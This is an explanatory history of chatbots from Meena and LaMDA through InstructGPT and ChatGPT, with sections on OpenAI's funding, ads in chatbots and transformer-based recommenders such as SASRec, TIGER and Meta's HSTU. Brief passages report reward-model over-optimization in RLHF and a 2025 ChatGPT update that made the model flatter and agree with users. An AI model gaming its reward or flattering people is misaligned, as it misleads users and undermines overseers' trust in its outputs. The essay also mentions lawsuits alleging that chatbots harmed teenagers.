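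Vinyals and Le measured the results by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The helpdesk model scored 8, compared with 18 for an n-gram model, and the film model scored 17, compared with 28. Adding Bahdanau's attention to the film model made no significant difference, perhaps because the words of a reply seldom match the words of the message one by one.

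The helpdesk model talked a person through a remote access problem, asking about the operating system and the error message before suggesting a login page. The film model answered that a cat has four legs and a spider has three. It also answered that it was a lawyer when someone asked about its job, then that it was a doctor when the same person asked what it did.

The contradiction comes from the training data. Subtitles contain lines by thousands of characters, and some character could plausibly give either answer. A translation model has less of this trouble because the source sentence determines most of what the translation should contain. Vinyals and Le also thought that predicting the next line was the wrong objective for conversation, since people talk to exchange information and often have longer-term aims. Still, human judges preferred their model to the older chatbot CleverBot on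 97 of 200 questions and preferred CleverBot on 60. They called 20 a tie and disagreed about the rest.

### Meena

Google's next major attempt, Meena, was a much larger network trained on much more conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described the model, which had 2.6 billion parameters. The team included Le and Minh-Thang Luong, who had tested dot-product attention for translation. Meena was an encoder-decoder that used a variant of the transformer found by an automated search, and it took up to seven earlier messages as input. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations for 30 days, using 2,048 TPU cores.

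To choose a reply, the program drew 20 candidates at random according to the model's probabilities and kept the most probable one. The method that translation programs use, which builds up a probable sentence step by step, gave dull answers. With that method, when asked why it liked the ocean, the model wrote variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it."

The team asked human raters whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it would also suit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The second question matters because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sense. It scored zero for specificity, so its average was 35%.

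In free conversation, people averaged 86% on this measure and Meena 79%. The older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot both scored 56%, Microsoft's DialoGPT 48% and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce 31%. The comparison was unfair to XiaoIce because its makers had designed it for long-term engagement and because most testers shared one account, which confused its record of the user.

Adiwardana and colleagues also compared versions of Meena with each other. Versions with lower perplexity got higher human ratings, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the ratings. This suggested that engineers could improve a chatbot just by making it better at predicting the next token. But all the versions had learned from the same data, so the result didn't show that people could use perplexity to compare different kinds of chatbots.

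About a third of conversations with the basic version of Meena became repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena told a joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", then gave the same punchline to jokes about a chicken and a mouse. The team added a rule that discarded replies resembling earlier ones, which helped to raise the score from 74% to 79%.

### LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described Meena's successor, LaMDA, in *LaMDA* (January 2022). It was a decoder-only transformer with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. It learned from 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages, and training took nearly 58 days on 1,024 TPU chips. Le was again a co-author, as was Noam Shazeer, who had left Google by the time the paper came out.

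The team added three measures to Meena's two. Raters judged whether a reply was interesting and whether it was safe, meaning it followed a list of rules against things such as harmful advice and unfair bias. The third measure was groundedness. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, it was the share whose claims a known source could support.

LaMDA learned to predict these ratings itself. The program generated several candidates, threw out those that seemed unsafe, and ranked the others by

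$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The first scores 3.1 and the second 3.7, so the program sends the second, even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

LaMDA could check facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation, its draft reply included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the 1970s, after Miró's main career. The model searched for the two names, found no support, and replaced the claim with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's earlier work in Japanese flower arrangement.

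After this training, 92.3% of LaMDA's replies made sense, but only 73.2% of those with factual claims were grounded. Thoppilan and colleagues also had LaMDA play Mount Everest in conversations meant to teach people about the mountain, and about 30% of its responses contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. As a music recommender, it gave helpful answers 57% of the time. It had a few sample messages as a guide and no record of what anyone had listened to, so it used none of YouTube's or Netflix's methods.

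"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" describes LaMDA as a recipe for eventually making products and says that the version it presents is not final. It doesn't explain why Google hadn't released such a product.

### How OpenAI trained models to follow instructions

GPT-3 was a poor assistant because it had learned to continue text. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead of the story. This was a reasonable prediction, since a page that contains one assignment often contains others.

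Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations, using ordinary next-token prediction.
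2. For another 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, the model generated between four and nine answers each and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score.
3. The first model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them. A training program then adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of from correct answers.

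The reward model learns from pairs. If it gives the preferred answer a score of $r_w$ and the other answer $r_l$, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a score into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the model gives the contractor's choice a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it had the scores the wrong way round, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so the contractors' time went a long way.

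The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors and a program that pursues its scores hard enough will find answers it overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model of step 1. If $\pi$ is the probability the new model gives an answer and $\pi_0$ is the probability the old one gave it, the program maximizes

$$r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

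Suppose an answer scores 3, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the new model is 100 times as likely to write it as the old one was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, which leaves 2.54. (These figures are invented.)

In the result that got the most attention, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the models hadn't just learned the tastes of the people who had produced it.

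The small model had become better at doing what the prompt asked, but it didn't necessarily know as much as the large one. On a test of truthfulness, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. The larger models still made odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the 175-billion-parameter version gave several theories before adding that no scientific evidence supported them.

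The training also made the models worse at some older tasks, including translation from French to English. OpenAI recovered part of the loss by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training, but the translations were still worse than GPT-3's. However, the final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied the InstructGPT method to conversations. According to the company's announcement, human trainers wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the InstructGPT data. OpenAI started with a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series. It released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reported a million users within five days.

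### Did learning from preferences come from learning from clicks?

A reward model closely resembles a click predictor. Both learn to score an option a person chose above one they didn't, and the formulas can be identical. Bayesian personalized ranking, a standard way to train recommenders, minimizes $-\ln \sigma$ of the difference in score between an item a user chose and one the user didn't. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) shows that a newer method of training chatbots on preferences, which needs no separate reward model, takes the same form under certain conditions.

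But OpenAI took its method from research on robots and games. Ouyang and colleagues trace it to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Labels were cheap there too, with 5,000 costing about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano's team credited the formula to a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Recommender researchers could have drawn on the same model, so the shared formula is poor evidence that either field borrowed from the other.

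In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to control theory, psychology and economics. They mention that recommender systems face a similar problem of whether to follow what people say they want or what their behavior implies.

Translation has a better claim to have been an influence, because Ouyang and colleagues list work on it among the projects that shaped the research they built on, citing Bahdanau and Julia Kreutzer. One of Kreutzer's papers from that period, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), used clicks to try to improve the program that translated eBay's product titles from English into Spanish. The researchers first tried 148,000 star ratings from shoppers, but these did not correlate with bilingual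 experts' ratings. For example, experts gave one translation of a title about bean seeds 4.7 stars, but shoppers gave it one, perhaps because they were rating the beans instead of the translation.

Clicks worked better. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a product, the program rewarded translations of its title that used the shopper's words, such as "candado" instead of "cerradura". This improved both the translations' BLEU score and how well they matched searches. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) had already compared such feedback to clicks on adverts. If the eBay paper is the one OpenAI cited, it weakly connects clicks to ChatGPT through translation, but it is only one of many citations, and OpenAI's method used no clicks.

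The data were also very different. Search engine users often click after glancing at a title, while OpenAI's contractors read complete answers and compared them side by side. The contractors were more like the paid raters who evaluate Google's search results than like its users. But they judged answers to other people's questions, and agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. YouTube's engineers had run into a similar problem when they ranked videos by clicks.

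### Why didn't Google release a chatbot first?

Google says it held back its chatbots because they made too many mistakes and could have damaged its reputation. This is the best-supported explanation, partly because Google gave a version of it before ChatGPT existed. When it announced its chatbot Meena in January 2020, it said it was not releasing a demonstration because safety and bias were difficult to deal with.

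At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean said Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more cautiously, CNBC reported. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dean said Google's employees had been using an internal chatbot before ChatGPT came out. He said the company had judged it as a search product, which should be right nearly all the time, and overlooked how useful it would be for tasks that nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a letter. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that the company had been too scared to release a chatbot "because chatbots say dumb things".

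The worry was reasonable. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no support, and when Google hurried to answer ChatGPT with Bard in February 2023, an advert for the new chatbot contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI's chatbot made similar mistakes, but few people had expected a research preview from a small company to be reliable.

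Cost is a weaker explanation for why Google held back its chatbots. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Altman put ChatGPT's cost at a few cents per conversation. At two cents each, a billion conversations a day would cost about $7 billion a year, which is a good reason not to run a chatbot on every search. But Google could have limited the number of users, as it did in August 2022, when it let small groups try LaMDA in narrow demonstrations.

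Many outsiders think Google held back its chatbots to protect its advertising revenue. Search adverts brought in about $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue, and a person who gets a direct answer has less reason to click on an advert. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in February 2023 that chatbots would permanently lower the profit margins of search, which Google had to defend and Microsoft did not. Google certainly had this incentive, but nobody says in the first-hand accounts above that it was the deciding reason, and Nadella was promoting a rival product. Still, executives would be unlikely to admit to such a motive, so we can't rule it out.

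Google's organization also slowed it down, though the evidence is more about building models than releasing products. David Luan, who worked at both companies, told the Latent Space podcast in 2024 that Google Brain divided its chips among individual researchers. Anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade many colleagues to give up their share, whereas OpenAI could use most of its computers for one project. Google also had two large AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, which built separate language models until Google merged the laboratories in April 2023. Brin said in the same talk at Stanford that Google had underinvested after the transformer paper. This helps to explain why OpenAI had GPT-3 first, but Google had LaMDA well before ChatGPT appeared and had not decided to release it.

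OpenAI's staff told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that ChatGPT's success had surprised them too, since similar models had been available to programmers for months. OpenAI had less to lose than Google from a failed experiment, which may have mattered more than any difference in foresight.

### Microsoft's money and OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-3 on its early donations. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, but by its own account received only around $130 million. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment and pay returns. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

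Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier. It then built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, the companies announced a further investment, reportedly $10 billion. Microsoft got the right to use OpenAI's models and soon added one to its search engine, Bing.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to *Transformer先驱离开谷歌加入OpenAI，奥尔特曼：等了10年*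 (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

### Shazeer and the other transformer authors

Shazeer left Google in 2021 with Daniel De Freitas, who had led work on Meena. Shazeer had wanted to release a chatbot, and said in a 2023 interview that large companies faced too much brand risk "to ever launch anything fun". The two founded Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play fictional or historical characters. Investors soon valued it at $1 billion.

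In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders along with some of their staff. Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to press reports. Shazeer owned an estimated 30% to 40% of the company and received between $750 million and $1 billion, 第一财经 reports. Google made him a technical leader of Gemini, its main family of models.

Character.AI's history gives some support to Google's earlier caution. Several families sued the company and Google, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and other harm. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

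Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Shazeer would lead its research on model architecture. Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began, and that the ten-year wait had been worth it.

The other seven had left Google by the end of 2023. Illia Polosukhin co-founded NEAR, which became a blockchain company, Aidan Gomez co-founded the language-model company Cohere, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Jakob Uszkoreit started Inceptive, which uses neural networks to design RNA medicines, and Llion Jones co-founded the research company Sakana AI in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and Essential AI. Parmar later joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbots, and Vaswani went to NVIDIA in June 2026.

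### Adverts in chatbots

Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and each answer costs money to produce. In 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. On February 9, 2026, the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription.

The adverts are labelled and appear below the answers. OpenAI said they would not affect what ChatGPT wrote, that it would not sell conversations to advertisers, and that it would keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, the user's past chats and responses to earlier adverts. Someone asking for recipes might see an advert for a grocery delivery service. OpenAI therefore has the same prediction problem as Google's and Facebook's advertising systems. In March 2026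 Reuters reported that the test was already bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

Microsoft put adverts in Bing's chatbot in 2023. Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to select adverts and posts on Facebook and Instagram in December 2025. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of adverts, arguing that adverts would create an incentive to prolong conversations or steer them towards a purchase. Google put adverts in the AI-written answers of its search engine, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the company had no plans for them in the Gemini app. Google could afford to wait because its search adverts were still paying for the app.

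## Recommenders built on transformers

YouTube's 2016 recommender ignored the order in which a person watched videos. Two years later, researchers began using the transformer for recommendation, treating a person's history as a sentence and each item as a word. By 2026 Meta, Snapchat and the Chinese video company Kuaishou were using transformers to choose what to show their users.

### A purchase history as a sentence

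Kang and McAuley (2018) described SASRec, an early transformer-based recommender, in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. They borrowed the method from translation research and named the transformer's success there as their inspiration.

Suppose someone has bought a games console, some controllers, a novel and a racing game, in that order. SASRec is a small decoder, so in training it predicts the controllers from the console, the novel from the first two items, and the racing game from the first three. To recommend a new item, it uses all four purchases.

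Give each item an invented vector in which the first number stands for gaming and the second for reading. To keep the arithmetic short, let the queries, keys and values all equal these vectors, and leave out the rest of the layer. The query comes from the latest purchase, the racing game:

| Item | Vector | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.43 |
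| Controllers | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| Novel | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Racing game | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.43 |

The weighted average is about (1.84, 0.05). SASRec scores each candidate by a dot product, as the Netflix contestants did, so a steering wheel with the vector (2, 0) scores 3.69 and another novel with (0, 2) scores 0.10. With a plain average of the four vectors, (1.25, 0.5), they would score 2.5 and 1.0. Attention gave the purchased novel little weight because it has little to do with the latest purchase.

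To test SASRec, Kang and McAuley hid each person's last item among 100 random ones and counted how often it came in the top ten:

| Data | Most popular items | Best method based on the last item | Best earlier neural network | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 40.0% | 46.1% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Amazon games | 47.2% | 68.4% | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Steam video games | 71.7% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
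| MovieLens films | 43.3% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 82.5% |

SASRec performed best on every dataset, but on beauty products its lead over a much simpler method was small. People in that dataset had fewer than eight purchases on average, which gave attention few items to weigh. SASRec did slightly better there on a related measure when Kang and McAuley removed information about the order of purchases. Order information did help on the film dataset, which had about 164 ratings per person.

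The transformer's speed advantage also carried over to recommendation. SASRec took 1.7 seconds to go through the film data once on a single GPU, while a recurrent network took 30.7 seconds.

### BERT4Rec and the trouble with repeating its results

In *BERT4Rec*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied BERT's gap-filling exercise to shopping at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. They argued that the order of purchases is looser than the order of words, so a network should be able to use the purchases on both sides of a gap. For the history above, the program might show the network "console, ___, novel, ___" and train it to fill both gaps. There are six ways to blank out two of four items, so one history provides several exercises. To make a recommendation, the program adds a blank at the end of the history for the network to fill.

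BERT4Rec used BERT's design and training task but not its pretraining. Sun and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset, because purchases in different shops don't share background knowledge the way texts in one language do.

On average, BERT4Rec put the right item in the top ten 7% more often than its strongest competitor. To find out why, the team trained a version with only one blank at a time, which differed from SASRec mainly in looking both ways. On the beauty products, SASRec scored 26.5%, this version 29.4% and the full BERT4Rec 30.3%, so most of the gain came from the two-way view. (SASRec's score is far below the 48.5% in the earlier table partly because Alibaba's team favored popular items as the wrong answers, which makes them harder to rule out.)

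*A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that published comparisons of BERT4Rec with SASRec contradicted each other, and that the available implementations of BERT4Rec did not reproduce the original scores when run with their default settings. The study attributed this to insufficient training and found that BERT4Rec does match the best systems when trained long enough. Some papers therefore probably beat an undertrained version of it. A new recommender's lead of a few percent over older ones is weak evidence that it is better unless its designers trained the older ones just as carefully.

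### Semantic IDs

SASRec and BERT4Rec store a separate vector for every item. A service with billions of items needs an enormous table, and a new item's vector is useless until people have interacted with the item. Translation researchers solved a similar problem with rare words by splitting words into pieces.

Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, split items into pieces as well. Their system, TIGER, came from a team made up mostly of Google researchers. It gives each item a semantic ID, a short code based on the item's description:

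1. The program puts the product's title, brand, category and price into a sentence. A pretrained language model turns the sentence into 768 numbers, and a smaller network compresses these to 32.
2. The program compares the result with a codebook of 256 learned vectors and writes down the number of the closest one.
3. It subtracts that vector, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, and then does the same with a third.
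4. It adds a fourth number to tell apart any items that share the first three.

Suppose a shampoo's compressed vector is (5, 3). The closest entry in the first codebook is number 7, which is (4, 4), so the remainder is (1, −1). Entry 1 in the second codebook is (1, 0), which leaves (0, −1), and entry 4 in the third matches that exactly. The shampoo's ID is (7, 1, 4, 0). A conditioner at (5, 4) would also start with 7 and 1, so what the model learns about those codes from the shampoo also applies to the conditioner.

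TIGER then works like a translator. A history of four items becomes 16 code tokens plus one for the user. An encoder reads these tokens, and a decoder generates the four codes of the next item, keeping several likely partial sequences at each step.

TIGER needs only 4 × 256 = 1,024 item tokens, however many products there are. At 128 numbers per vector, storing a vector for each token takes about 131,000 numbers, while storing one for each of a million products would take 128 million. Four codes allow 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, though the paper mistakenly gives the figure as four trillion. The program still needs a list that matches codes to products, but the list contains only small whole numbers.

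Almost all possible semantic IDs belong to no product, since the test collections had only 10,000 to 20,000 items each, but only 0.1% to 1.6% of TIGER's top ten predictions were invalid. On the beauty products, the right item was among its top five predictions 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the best earlier systems. The top-ten scores were practically equal, at 6.48% and 6.47%. When the team replaced the semantic IDs with random ones, the top-ten score fell to 4.3%, so the meaning in the IDs helped. TIGER could also suggest products missing from its training data by looking for those whose first three codes matched a predicted ID.

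*IDs That Mean Something* (2026) traces the technique for making the codes to computer vision and methods for fast search, so the technique did not come from translation. The paper also reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used semantic IDs as inputs to ordinary ranking networks, which lets a firm benefit from the codes without replacing its whole recommender. *ActionPiece* (2025), a later method that divides histories of user actions into tokens, has a clearer link to translation because it cites the paper on Google's 2016 translator.

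### Meta's trillion-parameter recommender

Designs like DLRM relied on thousands of inputs that engineers had prepared, such as the share of cooking videos a person had clicked on. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that instead takes one long history of a person's actions and can work out such figures itself.

The history alternates between items and actions, for example "video A, liked, video B, skipped, video C". The network ranks video C by predicting the action that comes next. It finds candidates by predicting the next item the person will respond well to. It trains on a whole history in one pass, whereas older systems processed the history again for every item they had shown.

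Meta's HSTU network removes the softmax from the attention formula. Zhai and colleagues wanted the network to capture how strong an interest is, but softmax weights add up to one whether a person has watched one cooking video or ten. HSTU instead passes each score $x$ through the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, so a score of 2 gives a weight of 1.76, and ten such videos give a total of 17.6. The layer then rescales the combined vector to keep training stable, so it doesn't pass that total on directly. Removing the softmax still helped in a test on artificial data with a constantly changing set of items. HSTU ranked the right item in the top ten 8.9% of the time without the softmax and 6.2% with it, compared with 4.4% for a standard transformer.

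On histories of 8,192 tokens, HSTU ran 5.3 to 15.2 times as fast as transformers that used FlashAttention-2, an efficient GPU program for attention. Meta also shortened most long histories at random during training. One setting the team tried would cut a history of 8,192 tokens to about 1,350 tokens 97% of the time, reducing the number of comparisons for that history by a factor of 37. The shortening reduces accuracy only slightly because people's behavior is repetitive.

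The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3. But recommenders use only a few of their parameters at a time, so the amount of training computation is a fairer comparison. Zhai and colleagues reported that quality improved along a smooth curve as computation grew a thousandfold, up to about the level of GPT-3. They cited OpenAI's scaling laws and suggested that this might be the "ChatGPT moment" for recommendation. (Their chart of training computation counts a full year for recommenders, which never stop training.)

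In live tests, the new system improved Meta's metrics by 12.4%, and the company introduced it in several parts of a platform with billions of users. These are Meta's own measurements, but a live test is much stronger evidence than a score on old Amazon reviews.

A successor went into service by early 2026. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, described an 18-layer network that reads histories of 16,000 actions and trains on several hundred GPUs. Two changes made such long histories affordable:

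- The network adds each action's vector to its item's vector instead of giving the action a separate place. This halves the length of the history and cuts the comparisons to a quarter.
- Each item attends only to a limited number of others. Full attention over 16,000 items needs about 128 million comparisons in each layer. If each item attended to 500 others, the layer would need 8 million.

Ding and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model, inspired their approach of designing the network and its software together. They found that each unit of extra computation improved quality 5 times as much as with HSTU in training and 21 times as much in use. In live tests, consumption and engagement rose by 4% to 8%, but Meta's overall "topline" metrics rose by only 0.217%.

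### OneRec, PLUM and Snapchat

Most recommenders still find candidates and rank them in separate stages, as YouTube's did in 2016. Kuaishou's OneRec does both in one model that generates semantic IDs. Its first version had an encoder and a decoder, like TIGER. OneRec-V2 dropped the encoder, as language models had seven years earlier.

Kuaishou's researchers have also tried the reinforcement learning methods that improve chatbots. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) examine one called GRPO in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. The recommender generates several items, a second model scores them, and GRPO makes the items with above-average scores more likely. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it would promote the first item, leave the second alone and demote the third. The adjustments for demoted items can grow without limit, so a few bad suggestions may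 dominate the training. Zheng and colleagues capped these adjustments, which made training more stable. They tested this on public datasets, not on Kuaishou's users.

YouTube's PLUM starts from Google's Gemini, adds semantic IDs for videos to its vocabulary, continues its pretraining with them, and then fine-tunes it to recommend. Snapchat used much the same method with a far smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, as Collins, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation*. They first had the model describe videos from their semantic IDs, adjusting only the vectors of the new tokens, and then trained the whole model on users' histories. They also built the IDs so that videos with the same audience would tend to have similar ones.

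Their tests on past data separated the effects of design, size and language training. The score is how often at least one of 32 guesses matched a video the user later engaged with.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, like TIGER | 13 million | 15.3% |
| Encoder-decoder | 220 million | 23.0% |
| Decoder only | 13 million | 23.1% |
| Decoder only | 600 million | 34.1% |
| Same, pretrained on language | 600 million | 34.5% |
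| Same, after also learning to describe videos | 600 million | 34.7% |

The decoder did as well as an encoder-decoder 17 times its size, the reverse of what the T5 team had found for language tasks. Snapchat gained far more from the language model's architecture than from its knowledge of language, which added only about half a percentage point. After the model had learned to describe videos, its code vectors reflected the meaning of the descriptions, but most of this disappeared once it trained on users' behavior.

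The new system's score was more than double the old one's, but the effect on users was small. In a seven-day live test, viewing time rose by 0.37% (±0.27 points) and total time in the app rose by 0.09%. The effect was probably small largely because the model only suggests candidates, which a separate system then ranks. The codes, the model and the serving software also all changed together in the live test, so it can't show which of them helped.

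### The cost of writing codes

A recommender that writes codes has to write them for many candidates at once. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2026) found in *Separating Thinking from Spelling for Efficient Generative Recommendation* that, with 100 candidates, writing the codes took up to 91% of the generation time, much more than reading the history.

Snapchat avoided part of the problem by generating its suggestions once a day and storing them. It also rewrote its software after finding that GPUs spent only 12% to 15% of the running time generating codes. The new version handled almost 46 times as many users per GPU.

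Gusak and colleagues changed the model instead. A large network reads the history once and summarizes it in a couple of vectors, and a small decoder generates all the codes from that summary. On seven public datasets, this was about as accurate as using the large network throughout, and it handled 3.2 to 8.6 times as many requests within a 50-millisecond limit. The first neural translators also compressed a whole sentence into a fixed summary. Here the summary has to support only a few codes, so less important information is lost. The method has trouble with music, where people often return to a particular song, so the team had to add a way to copy items directly from the history.

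### Do semantic IDs scale?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View*, found that systems like TIGER, unlike language models, soon stop improving as they get larger. They tested transformers with between 300,000 and 3.1 billion parameters on three sets of Amazon reviews, and accuracy stopped improving at about 13 million parameters. Recommenders built from language models with up to 14 billion parameters did worse than the small transformer. Using a larger language model to process the product descriptions didn't help, and longer codes or bigger codebooks generally made things worse.

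Liu and colleagues blame the codes for keeping too little of each description. When they also gave the recommender the full description vectors, accuracy rose, and rose more for a larger model. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites separate evidence that turning vectors into codes substantially changes which items count as close neighbors.

They also tried a version without codes, in which a language model read the product descriptions as plain text and wrote the title of the next product. It kept improving up to 14 billion parameters, where it outperformed the best system with semantic IDs by up to 20%. It was also better at recommending products missing from the training data. But a title is usually longer than four tokens, so each recommendation takes much more computation.

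The best reply is that these datasets are tiny. A standard version of the beauty collection has only about 199,000 interactions, so it is unsurprising that a model with billions of parameters gained nothing from them. Snapchat's decoder, which also used semantic IDs, was still improving at 600 million parameters when trained on the company's own data. Three researchers worked on both papers, and Liu and colleagues accept that industrial data might change their result. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the result, because the text-based models improved with the same reviews. Those models could use what they had learned in pretraining, whereas semantic IDs seem to prevent a model from using most of that knowledge.

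Meta's scaling claim doesn't depend on the answer, because HSTU gives each item its own vector. This requires the giant embedding tables that semantic IDs were meant to replace, but Meta can afford them.

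## Who paid for each step and what the money changed

Meta funds its recommenders with advertising revenue and uses them to sell more adverts. Earlier projects had a wider range of backers, including the Canadian government, the US military, a DVD rental company and the donors to a nonprofit.

### The ten cases side by side

The last two columns list what later projects are known to have used.

| Case | Who paid | Immediate purpose | Methods passed on | Hardware, software, people, data or money passed on |
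|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2007 translator | Google, with a contest backed by DARPA | Winning the contest, then a public service | Few, since neural networks replaced its word counts | Software for running a large language model quickly |
| Netflix Prize and word2vec | Netflix for the prize, Google for word2vec | Predicting film ratings; learning word vectors | Matrix factorization, word vectors | 100 million film ratings |
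| Neural translation and attention, 2014 | Mostly public bodies in Montreal; Google for its own system | Translating sentences | Encoder-decoder, attention | Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI |
| Google's neural translator and the TPU | Google | Better translation, affordable speech recognition | Word pieces | TPUs, TensorFlow |
| Recommenders at YouTube, Google Play and Facebook | Google and Facebook | More viewing, installs and clicks | Ranking methods, used in other recommenders | Meta's spare GPUs |
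| The transformer | Google | Faster and better translation | The transformer itself | Its eight inventors, who all left Google |
| GPT, BERT and T5 | OpenAI's donors, then Microsoft; Google | One model for many language tasks | Pretraining, fine-tuning, prompting | Models anyone could download, such as BERT and GPT-2 |
| Google Search | Google, from search adverts | Ranking web pages | None known in chatbots | Advertising revenue |
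| Chatbots | Google; OpenAI with Microsoft | Conversation and following instructions | Reinforcement learning methods, now tried in recommenders | Staff who moved between Google, Character.AI and OpenAI |
| Transformer recommenders | Mainly Meta, Google, Kuaishou and Snapchat | Choosing videos, posts and products | Semantic IDs, so far used in recommenders | None known so far |

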